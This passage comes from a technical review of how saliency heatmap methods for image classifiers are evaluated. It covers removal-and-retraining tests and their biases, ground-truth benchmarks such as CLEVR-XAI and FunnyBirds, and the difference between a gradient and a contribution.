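| 50% | 27.7 | 38.1 | 49.2 | 45.4 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 8.0 |

On the ResNet-50, sensitivity analysis beat the random control at every fraction from 10% to 90%. With half the pixels removed, it led the control by more than ten points but trailed SmoothGrad (18.5%) and Integrated Gradients (20.9%) when these also ranked pixels by magnitude. On the Swin Transformer, it did worse than the control from 20% onwards. The missing sign can't explain this, because the ranking here deliberately ignores sign.

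Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, partly because this ranks Integrated Gradients first on their three small data sets, as they expected from its theory. That is a weak reason to trust a test whose purpose is to find out which method is best. On the Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients did little better than the random control, whether the top-ranked pixels were kept or removed.

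### A correct heatmap can fail

Retraining produces a different network from the one the heatmap explains. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the altered images, and the new network can use any of it. Suppose a classifier recognises roosters by the comb alone, and a heatmap marks the comb. After the test removes the comb from every image, the new network learns to recognise roosters by the wattle. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap gets a bad score even though it described the original classifier correctly.

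Hooker and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. In their example, a simple rule uses only some of several redundant features, and a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one because it sometimes removes the unused features too. They proposed computing new heatmaps after each round of retraining, so that once the comb has been removed, the next heatmap marks the wattle. Their experiments were too large for them to do this.

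They argued that deep networks don't need the remedy because every input can contribute to their output. But an input may contribute very little, and the 63.53% accuracy with nine tenths of the pixels missing shows that photographs contain a lot of redundancy. A poor ROAR score may therefore mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that the image contains the same evidence in more than one place.

The toy example with the subtracted noise has the opposite problem. A heatmap that marks the noise feature is right about the model, but ROAR penalises it because removing that feature may barely reduce a new model's accuracy.

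### The holes can give the answer away

Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the missing area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a task in which the classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test cuts a hole on the left in one class of images and on the right in the other. The retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the hole alone, so its accuracy stays high and the heatmap scores badly, even though it marked the object correctly.

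They made the argument precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels are missing) and x′ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class that remains in the altered image, which largely determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information about the class that the remaining pixel values give someone who already knows the mask. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the holes are all one flat colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is close to zero and doesn't cancel the second.

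Rong and colleagues measured the size of the leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white pictures with no pixel values from the photographs. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. The masks can be this informative because they come from a classifier that has already recognised the object. A second small network identified almost perfectly which pixels of an altered image had the fill colour, which confirmed that the mask is easy to recover.

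Their masks came from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and noisy averages of the two, so they don't show how much masks from the plain gradient leak. F-Fidelity's random removals avoid this kind of leak.

### ROAD: hide the holes and skip the retraining

If visible holes cause the leak, a less visible filling should reduce it. Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on the four that share an edge with it as on the four diagonal ones:

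$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\sum_{\text{edge}}x+\tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x$$

If the edge neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, each missing pixel has its own equation, and a computer solves them together. A little random noise then hides the exact pattern, which a network could otherwise learn to spot. This method is called noisy linear imputation.

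They ranked eight heatmap methods on CIFAR-10, in both removal orders, with and without retraining. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, measured by rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
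| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, the rankings from the two removal orders showed no agreement. Within the Integrated Gradients family, the SmoothGrad version ranked last when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least relevant pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked first in both orders.

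Retraining also made much less difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it and named the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. They repeated the comparison on Food 101, training more than a thousand networks, and the rankings with and without retraining still agreed well. The two removal orders agreed better than before with retraining, but slightly less well without retraining, which ROAD omits.

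Agreement makes a test more convenient, but two tests can agree because they share a bias. The eight methods didn't include the plain gradient, so these results don't change its score.

### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias shared by ROAR and ROAD. When they blurred heatmaps without looking at the image or the model again, the blurred versions usually scored better on both.

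They showed that blurring can't add information about the model. Let Z stand for the trained model and the explanation method, X for the image, A for the heatmap and Ã for the blurred heatmap. Anyone who has A can compute Ã without knowing Z. So for a given image, Ã can't reveal more about Z than A already does:

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The same limit applies to the mask and the altered image, because the test computes both from the image and the blurred heatmap.

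An example with two pixels shows that a heatmap can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. The heatmap gives one pixel the value 2 and the other the value 1, depending on Z, and the test removes the pixel with the higher value. When it removes the second pixel, the label can still be read from the first. A new heatmap gives the first pixel the sum of the two original values and the second pixel a number slightly below that sum. The sum is always 3, so the first pixel always has the higher value. The test then always removes the pixel that determines the label, which is the best possible result, although the new heatmap would be the same for any model.

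For real images, Song and colleagues smoothed either with a Gaussian blur one pixel wide or by replacing each value with the largest in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They tested nine heatmaps, including baselines, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (bird photographs), with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels removed. Each of the 81 comparisons used accuracy averaged over five runs. The table shows how often smoothing improved the score.

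| Test | Gaussian blur | Largest neighbouring value |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Some of the improvements were small, and the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same heatmaps and images. But the direction was very consistent except for Grad-CAM, which had mixed results, probably because its heatmaps are already so coarse that further smoothing hardly changes them.

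The proof doesn't establish that the blurred heatmaps are worse explanations. Averaging a noisy measurement with its neighbours also discards information, yet the average can be closer to the true value. A blurred heatmap might likewise rank the regions of an image more accurately than the speckled original, in which case it would deserve the better score.

A second experiment is harder to explain away. Song and colleagues compared two random controls on CUB-200, neither of which uses the model. One removes scattered pixels, as ROAR's usual control does, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The retrained network's accuracy, in percent, was:

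| Area removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A rectangle in a random place scores very well on ROAR. For comparison, removing 90% of the pixels using SmoothGrad-Squared reduced accuracy on Birdsnap to 12.4%. The two experiments used different bird photographs and different training, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but a method can clearly produce a very large fall in accuracy without using any information about the model.

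### Why scattered gradients lose

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share an edge in CIFAR-10 images. If a single pixel is missing, its neighbours still show roughly what was there, and a retrained network can learn to use them. Removing 90% of the pixels at random from a 224 × 224 image leaves about 5,000 spread over the whole picture, about as many as in a 71 × 71 thumbnail, in which most birds would still be recognisable. Masking 90% of the same image with a centred square leaves only a frame about six pixels wide.

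Gradient heatmaps are speckled, so their top-ranked pixels tend to be scattered rather than grouped in a solid patch. Suppose the classifier relies on a bird's head, and the largest gradients fall on every third pixel of it. Removing those pixels leaves two thirds of the head in place, and the retrained network can still use it. If a smooth heatmap marks the whole head, removing the marked pixels removes all of it. ROAR would rate the smooth heatmap much higher, even though both heatmaps mark the same part of the bird. ROAD's filling makes this worse in one respect, because it restores a lone missing pixel from its neighbours more accurately than the middle of a large hole.

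Song and colleagues measured how speckled each heatmap's mask was by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. Across the unblurred methods, this measure accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the data set and the fraction removed. Together with the random rectangles, this correlation suggests that smoothness itself is responsible for a large part of the score, although the correlation alone could mean that better methods happen to produce smoother heatmaps.

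Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered more widely across the image. They called for research into why this helps. It may help because the two methods locate the object more reliably, or because a compact hole is harder for the retrained model to recover from, and the ROAR scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to the plain squared gradient, whose lead of 1.4 points over the random control may underrate how well it finds the relevant area.

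ROAR is still in use. In their 2026 overview, Sarpong and Commey describe it as one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for the shift away from the training data, though they note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10 as evidence for a new method. With half the pixels removed, the new method reduced accuracy to about 30%, lower than any of its rivals did. This lead is hard to interpret without knowing how smooth each method's heatmaps are, and Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the score.

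A better random control would help more. ROAR compares every method with the removal of scattered random pixels, which is about the easiest kind of damage to recover from. An experimenter could give each method a control with holes of the same size and shape in the wrong places, for example by using the method's heatmaps for other images, as Brocki and Chung did in their test without retraining. The experiment would then compare a speckled gradient heatmap with equally speckled noise, and SmoothGrad-Squared with equally compact blobs.

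## How do heatmaps score when the right answer is known?

Another way to score a heatmap is to compare it with a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that the right answer depends on. This changes neither the image nor the classifier, whereas removal tests alter the image and retraining also replaces the classifier. Scoring is easy once the mask exists, but it is hard to be sure that the classifier relies on the pixels in it.

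### Object boxes and the pointing game

For photographs, the usual mask is a box drawn around the object. The experimenter keeps the part of the heatmap above some threshold and measures its overlap with the box, usually as intersection over union. This is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest heatmap value. If that pixel lies on the object, the heatmap scores a hit, and a method's score is the fraction of its heatmaps that score hits.

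*Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) calls the pointing game "extremely loose", because the rest of the heatmap can be anything. A method can also score well without examining the classifier. The object in a photograph is often in the middle, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* notes that always guessing the centre of the image gives a good score.

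A more serious problem is that classifiers use backgrounds. Some fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others label an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". A faithful heatmap then marks the background, like the water around the boats in the earlier example, and misses the box. Intersection over union also penalises a heatmap that marks only a cow's head, even if the classifier needs only the head. These scores measure how well a heatmap finds objects, which is the same as faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the whole object and nothing else.

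Tjoa and Guan drew their own images to get a more precise mask. Each shows a simple cell, and the mask separates the body of the cell from the feature that distinguishes its class, such as a bar across the middle. With one of their three networks, AlexNet, sensitivity analysis had the highest recall of eight methods, meaning it marked the largest share of the mask. It also marked more of the background than most of the other methods.

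The scoring favoured sensitivity analysis in one respect, because negative values never counted as hits and sensitivity analysis produces none. Tjoa and Guan saw that DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, often put negative values in the right places, and that its recall would have been much better if the scoring had ignored the sign.

### Questions that select one object

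CLEVR-XAI replaces photographs with computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. There are 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten objects in random positions, often partly hiding one another. Each scene comes with about four simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", each describing exactly one object. The rendering software can output exactly which pixels belong to that object, and these form the mask. Another question about the same picture can have a different mask, so a heatmap method that always marks the same place can't do well.

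The tested model is a Relation Network. A small convolutional network turns the picture into feature maps, and another network turns the question into a list of numbers. The model joins every pair of feature-map cells with those numbers, processes each pair, adds up the results, and chooses one of 28 answers. It was trained on about 700,000 questions about 70,000 other images, and it answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The heatmaps explained the logit of the model's answer, and the evaluation included only questions the model answered correctly.

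The benchmark has two measures. Let G be the mask, K the number of pixels in it, and R the heatmap, with no negative values. Then

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{\left|\,\text{top }K\text{ pixels}\cap G\,\right|}{K}$$

Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

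Suppose an image has six pixels. The three in the mask have heatmap values of 10, 1 and 1, and the three outside it have 2, 2 and 0. The total is 16, of which 12 lies in the mask, so the mass accuracy is 0.75. The top three values are 10, 2 and 2, and only one of them is in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.33. If we square every value, the ranking stays the same, but the mass accuracy rises to 102/110, or 0.93. The method of combining colour channels that gave the highest mass accuracy also squares the values, so a high mass accuracy may mean only that the few largest values are in the right place.

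The table gives the mean scores for all correctly answered simple questions, and for those about objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass, all | Mass, large objects | Rank, all | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
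| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The version of the gradient that scored best on rank accuracy took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. This is Simonyan and colleagues' form of sensitivity analysis, so the 0.34 is a score for that method, not the signed version.

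These tables have no random control, but if the heatmap values were in random order, both measures would on average equal the share of the image that the object covers. An object of 1,000 pixels would cover about 6% of the network's 128×128-pixel input. Sensitivity analysis therefore scores well above chance, although far below LRP.

On large objects, the gradient's median mass accuracy is 0.93, close to LRP's 0.94. The paper treats questions about small and partly hidden objects as harder, and on these the model may be uncertain and rely on several objects. But restricting the test to questions that the model answered with a probability above 0.99999 raised the gradient's mass accuracy only from 0.49 to 0.51, so uncertainty is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

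Imprecise edges might explain more. Tjoa and Guan describe sensitivity heatmaps as having a halo around the relevant area. A halo two pixels wide around a 10-by-10 object covers 96 pixels, almost as many as the object. Around a 32-by-32 object, it covers 272 pixels, about a quarter as many as the object. The same small error would therefore lower the score much more for a small object. Nobody has tested this explanation on CLEVR-XAI.

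The benchmark also has 100,000 complex questions, which may involve comparing or counting objects. Rank accuracy on the non-counting questions, using the strictest mask, was 0.28 for the gradient and 0.64 for LRP. The order of the methods stayed much the same.

### How much tuning, and whose right answer?

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* chose each method's settings on the same questions it used to score the method. This helps methods with many settings more than the gradient, which has few. SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and weak noise. With the settings Smilkov and colleagues recommend, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower, close to that of the plain gradient. LRP's result depends on its sharing rule. The winning version passes on only the positive parts in every hidden layer, while the version with a small constant in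 the denominator did very poorly when applied throughout the network. Wojciech Samek, one of LRP's inventors, co-wrote the paper.

Integrated Gradients changed the most. With a black reference image, the standard choice, it scored 0.27 on both measures. The 0.71 comes from a grey reference with the average colour of the training images. The surface in these scenes is also grey, close to the reference colour, so it gets values near zero however the network uses it. This probably also explains why 97% of the method's total value lay on objects of some kind, compared with 66% for the gradient.

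The gradient's remaining 34% fell on the empty surface, which contains no answer to any question. This is scored as an error because the mask marks where the evidence is, whereas sensitivity analysis measures what would happen if a pixel changed. The network might respond to a dark spot on the surface as it would to part of an object, so it may really be sensitive there.

The mask also shows what the question requires, which may differ from what the network uses. To answer a question about an object's shape, the network could use the object's shadow, which is outside the mask. The paper checked for this with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. If the network often used areas outside the mask to answer other questions, the scores should have been clearly higher for colour. They hardly changed. LRP's mass accuracy went from 0.85 to 0.87, the gradient's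 stayed at 0.49, and the gradient's rank accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.37.

The paper concludes that the network relies mainly on the target object, whatever the question. The check is useful but partly circular, because it uses the same heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to test. Even a colour question also requires the network to find the right object. To pick out the only small metal sphere, it may have to rule out other objects, and a faithful heatmap could then mark those as well.

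### Planting the evidence

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to tests on designed data because a trained model may not use all the features the experimenter intended, or may use others too. One response is to design the data so that the model can succeed only by using the intended features.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of X-ray images from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of every image. A model could learn to recognise cancer from the timestamp or from the tissue, so adding a timestamp to the images of one class doesn't establish what the model uses. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* had trained a classifier on images of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and treated the background as the right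 answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

Their solution is to destroy the other evidence. In their main experiment they:

1. took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones
2. altered part of every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and left the negative ones unchanged
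3. trained a classifier on the result and kept it only if it got more than 95% of the test images right

The species no longer predicts the label, so a model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. With 200 test images, the probability that it gets 95% right by luck is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A heatmap should put nearly all its value in the area where the alteration can occur. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of value in that area in the same way as mass accuracy, using absolute values.

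The area has to include every place where an alteration could have been. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a heatmap that marks that edge is correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 passed the accuracy threshold. They tested five heatmap methods, including sensitivity analysis, which adds up the absolute values of the gradient over the colour channels. None of the methods consistently put nearly all its value in the right area. The best was a version of SHAP, which is based on a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. It put 69% of its value in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. The gradient's scores were plotted, but no average was given.

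In another experiment, they kept some of the original evidence, so that the label matched the species with a probability r between 0.5 and 1. The model could then use both the species and the alteration, so the right share for the alteration was no longer 100%. The rule from game theory gives a lower limit on that share. Suppose r is 0.8 and the model is always right. Its accuracy would be 50% with neither kind of evidence, at most 80% with the species alone, and 100% with the alteration alone. The alteration adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, an average of at least 35. The two kinds of evidence add 50 points in total, so the alteration should get at least 35/50, or 70%. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r.

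For watermarks, the gradient stayed within this limit on images with a watermark but not on images without one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is present and otherwise predicts the negative class by default. If so, images without a watermark may have no particular region for the heatmap to highlight. A doctor who looked only at heatmaps of negative predictions could then miss the timestamp.

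### Removing a beak

Zhou and colleagues' test shows where the evidence is but not how much each part of it matters. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured this by removing whole body parts from computer-drawn birds. Each of the 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can draw the same bird in the same scene without its beak, so the beak doesn't have to be covered with a black square or replaced with a guess at what was behind it. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the classifier had already seen birds with missing parts.

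For each of 500 test birds, they removed one part at a time and recorded how far the logit fell. They then added up the heatmap values on each part and computed ρ, the rank correlation between the five totals and the five falls. The correctness score is

$$\text{correctness}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\bar\rho$$

where the bar denotes the average over all birds. A score of 1 means that the order is always right, and a random order would get 0.5 on average.

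The other two scores are completeness and contrastivity. Completeness measures whether a heatmap marks the parts needed for the decision without marking unnecessary ones. Contrastivity measures whether the heatmap changes with the class. The experimenter picks two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird, and the heatmap for each species should highlight the shared pair more strongly. The overall score is the average of all three scores.

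Hesse and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient. The closest method they tested was gradient times input.

| Method | Overall, VGG-16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT | Correctness, VGG-16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
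| Integrated Gradients, without sign | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Gradient times input barely beat a random order in correctness. Its score of 0.51 on the vision transformer corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.02. Integrated Gradients did better, but its score of 0.67 on VGG-16 still corresponds to a correlation of only 0.34.

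Dropping the sign from Integrated Gradients made its heatmaps slightly more complete and much less contrastive. On the vision transformer, for example, contrastivity fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative values help identify parts that don't belong to the class. Sensitivity analysis also discards the sign, so it might have the same weakness, but this result is only an indirect hint.

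Like SaCo, the test can miss duplicated evidence, such as a beak and a tail that are each enough to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-part measure treats the parts as if the model processed them separately.

Researchers still use FunnyBirds. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) reported a correctness of 0.64, a completeness of 0.78 and a contrastivity of 0.92 for their new method on a ResNet-50, the best results in their comparison. They chose the other methods by their results on pixel deletion and insertion, and so left out Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues had reported 0.59, 0.86 and 0.98 for Integrated Gradients on the same kind of network. The two set-ups may differ in detail, since their scores for Grad-CAM don't match exactly, but Integrated Gradients might well have scored higher than the new method on completeness and contrastivity.

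### Networks built by hand

An experimenter who sets every weight in a network knows exactly what the network does. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues proposed testing heatmaps on such networks. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into *XAI-Units*, a collection of small tests, each with a network built to show one kind of behaviour. The right value for a feature is usually the change in the output when the experimenter sets that feature to zero.

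Lee and colleagues also left out the plain gradient and tested gradient times input instead. The table gives the mean squared error for some of their hand-built networks, so lower is better. Shapley sampling adds the features in many random orders and averages the change each one makes.

| What the network computes | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
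| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Weights that depend on another feature | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Features that cancel others | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The plain gradient would fail the weighted sum, the easiest test in the collection, even though it correctly measures how strongly the output reacts to each feature. If a feature has the value 3 and the weight 2, setting it to zero lowers the output by 6. Gradient times input gives 6, but the gradient gives 2.

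Gradient times input fails when features cancel each other. Suppose one feature would add 1 to the output, but another is switched on and blocks it. Lee and colleagues count the right scores as +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. In their network, the second feature blocks the first by turning off a unit, so the gradient is zero and gradient times input gives both features 0. When they trained ordinary networks on the same data, the method's error fell to 0.108, perhaps because a trained network spreads the cancelling over many units.

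Even when every weight is known, the right answer depends partly on a convention. Shapley sampling would give the two cancelling features ½ and −½, because it averages over both orders of adding them. The benchmark removes them in one fixed order and counts the difference between its values and Shapley sampling's as an error. The 0.073 in the second row has the same cause.

Another test includes features that add the same amount to every class's logit. These features don't affect the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a heatmap should give them a score of zero. The plain gradient would pass this test if computed for the probability but fail if computed for the logit. DeepLIFT should have passed too, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied one step of the method in the wrong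 place. After they fixed this, the error was zero. Hand-built networks can therefore expose faults in software as well as in methods.

Lee and colleagues used trained networks to test heatmaps on images of shapes and dinosaurs placed on textured backgrounds. They measured how much of each heatmap's value lay on the object. When every object appeared equally often on every background, 95.5% of the value from gradient times input lay on the object in a convolutional network, but only 70.8% in a vision transformer. When certain objects usually came with certain backgrounds, the figure for the convolutional network fell to 49.7%.

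The heatmaps behind the last figure may be correct despite the poor score, because the network could now use the background and probably did. The 70.8% is harder to interpret. The transformer may have used the background even when it was uninformative, or the heatmaps may describe transformers less well. Nobody set the transformer's weights by hand, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

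### A useful feature that carries no information

In statistics, a suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the answer but improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The subtracted noise in the discussion of ROAR was an example. A small calculation shows why such variables are a problem for ground-truth masks.

Let the label s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise n be −2, 0 or 2, also with equal probability and independent of the label. The model receives two features:

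$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The second feature is independent of the label, so a model that has only this feature is right half the time. The first feature alone determines the label when it is 3 or −3, which happens in a third of cases. Otherwise it is 1 or −1, and both labels are equally likely. The best possible accuracy with only the first feature is therefore ⅓ + ½ × ⅔, or 67%. But a model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, so it is always right.

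Suppose an experimenter builds a mask from the features that carry information about the label, which here is only x₁. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1), so sensitivity analysis rates the two features equally and gets a mass accuracy of 0.5. Half of the heatmap counts as wrong under this mask, even though the heatmap correctly describes the model, which relies on both features equally.

The better answer depends on what the heatmap is for. A mark on x₂ would mislead a doctor who wants to know where a disease shows up in a scan. But an engineer who wants to know what could make the model fail needs that mark, because the model goes wrong if anything disturbs x₂.

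Zhou and colleagues argue that any reliance on features independent of the label harms performance. This is true of their example, a white border added to randomly chosen images, because the border is unrelated to everything else in the picture, but it isn't true of x₂. Their own experiment may contain a similar case, an alteration that dims the centre of the photograph. Some photographs are dark anyway, so a sensible way to detect the dimming is to compare the centre with the edges. The edges lie outside the mask and by themselves give no information about the label, but a good model may use them for this comparison. If it does, a faithful heatmap would mark the edges and score lower.

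CLEVR-XAI could have the same problem, because the lighting varies between scenes and the grey surface shows how bright the lighting is. A network might use the surface to correct its estimate of an object's colour. If so, some of the importance that sensitivity analysis assigned to the background could be accurate, though nobody has measured how much.

Masks that come from the model itself avoid this difficulty. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, the model's output is 1, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 3. The right value for x₂ is therefore −2 by the rule Lee and colleagues use, so a heatmap that assigns it zero is wrong.

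## Why does a large gradient not mean a large contribution?

The model x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (1, −1) for every input, but the contributions of its two features depend on their values. Relative to zero, features of 3 and 2 contribute 3 and −2, while features of 1 and 0 contribute 1 and 0. A gradient describes how the score responds to a slight change in each feature, whereas a contribution is a feature's share of the present score. Most of the tests so far assess how well a heatmap shows contributions, so a sensitivity heatmap can show the gradient correctly and still score badly.

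### What the heatmap values add up to

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define sensitivity analysis with squared derivatives and point out what the values add up to:

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right)^2=\|\nabla S\|^2$$

The heatmap's values add up to the squared length of the gradient. The length is the fastest rate at which the score can rise when all the pixels change together in the best proportions, so the heatmap divides up the steepness of the score, not the score itself. In the toy network, the squared derivatives are 4 and 16, which add up to 20, while the logit is 2. Doubling both pixel values doubles the logit to 4, but the squares still add up to 20. Arras and colleagues write that the total is "not directly related to the amount of evidence" for the class.

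Montavon and colleagues say that for a network that detects cars, a sensitivity analysis heatmap shows what makes the image "more/less a car" rather than what makes it a car.

Samek and colleagues illustrated the difference in their 2017 overview with the photograph of the rooster, in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. Sensitivity analysis marks the flowers, although they are no evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably raise the class score. The researchers gave this as the reason the method did badly in their removal tests.

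The example is inexact, though, because turning petals into feathers is a large, coordinated change, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. The petals get high values only if a very slight tint changes the score.

### A large weight on a small value

An input's gradient and its contribution can differ even when the score is a simple linear function. For example, with inputs a = 0.1 and b = 2, the score 3a + b is 2.3.

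| Feature | Value | Derivative | Score after setting it to zero | Contribution relative to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The gradient ranks *a* first, but a removal test that replaces values with zero ranks *b* first by a wide margin. When the heatmap uses squared derivatives, *a* gets 90% of its total value but supplies only 13% of the score.

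Ancona and colleagues give the example of a person whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, which will yield $105,000 and $10,000. The second investment has the larger derivative, so it is the better place for the next dollar, but the first contributes most of the $115,000 because far more money went into it. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives local attributions and the products of derivative and investment global attributions, and they think people usually want the global kind from an explanation.

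### When the score has levelled off

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value solves the problem for a linear model. It doesn't help when the score has stopped responding to the feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives this example, with x = 2:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so sensitivity analysis and gradient times input both assign the feature zero relevance, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the path from x = 0 to x = 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the full change in the output.

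This flattening is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, describes a two-input example equivalent to 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are zero. Setting one input to zero doesn't change the output either, because the other keeps it at 1, like the second dog in the earlier photograph. With zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give each input a contribution of ½.

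Gradients can also overstate an input's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01, its derivative is 1, but its output is only 0.01. Gradient times input assigns x a contribution of 10.01, about a thousand times the output.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs and gradually brightened each from black to its normal appearance. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits also levelled off, so softmax wasn't the only cause.

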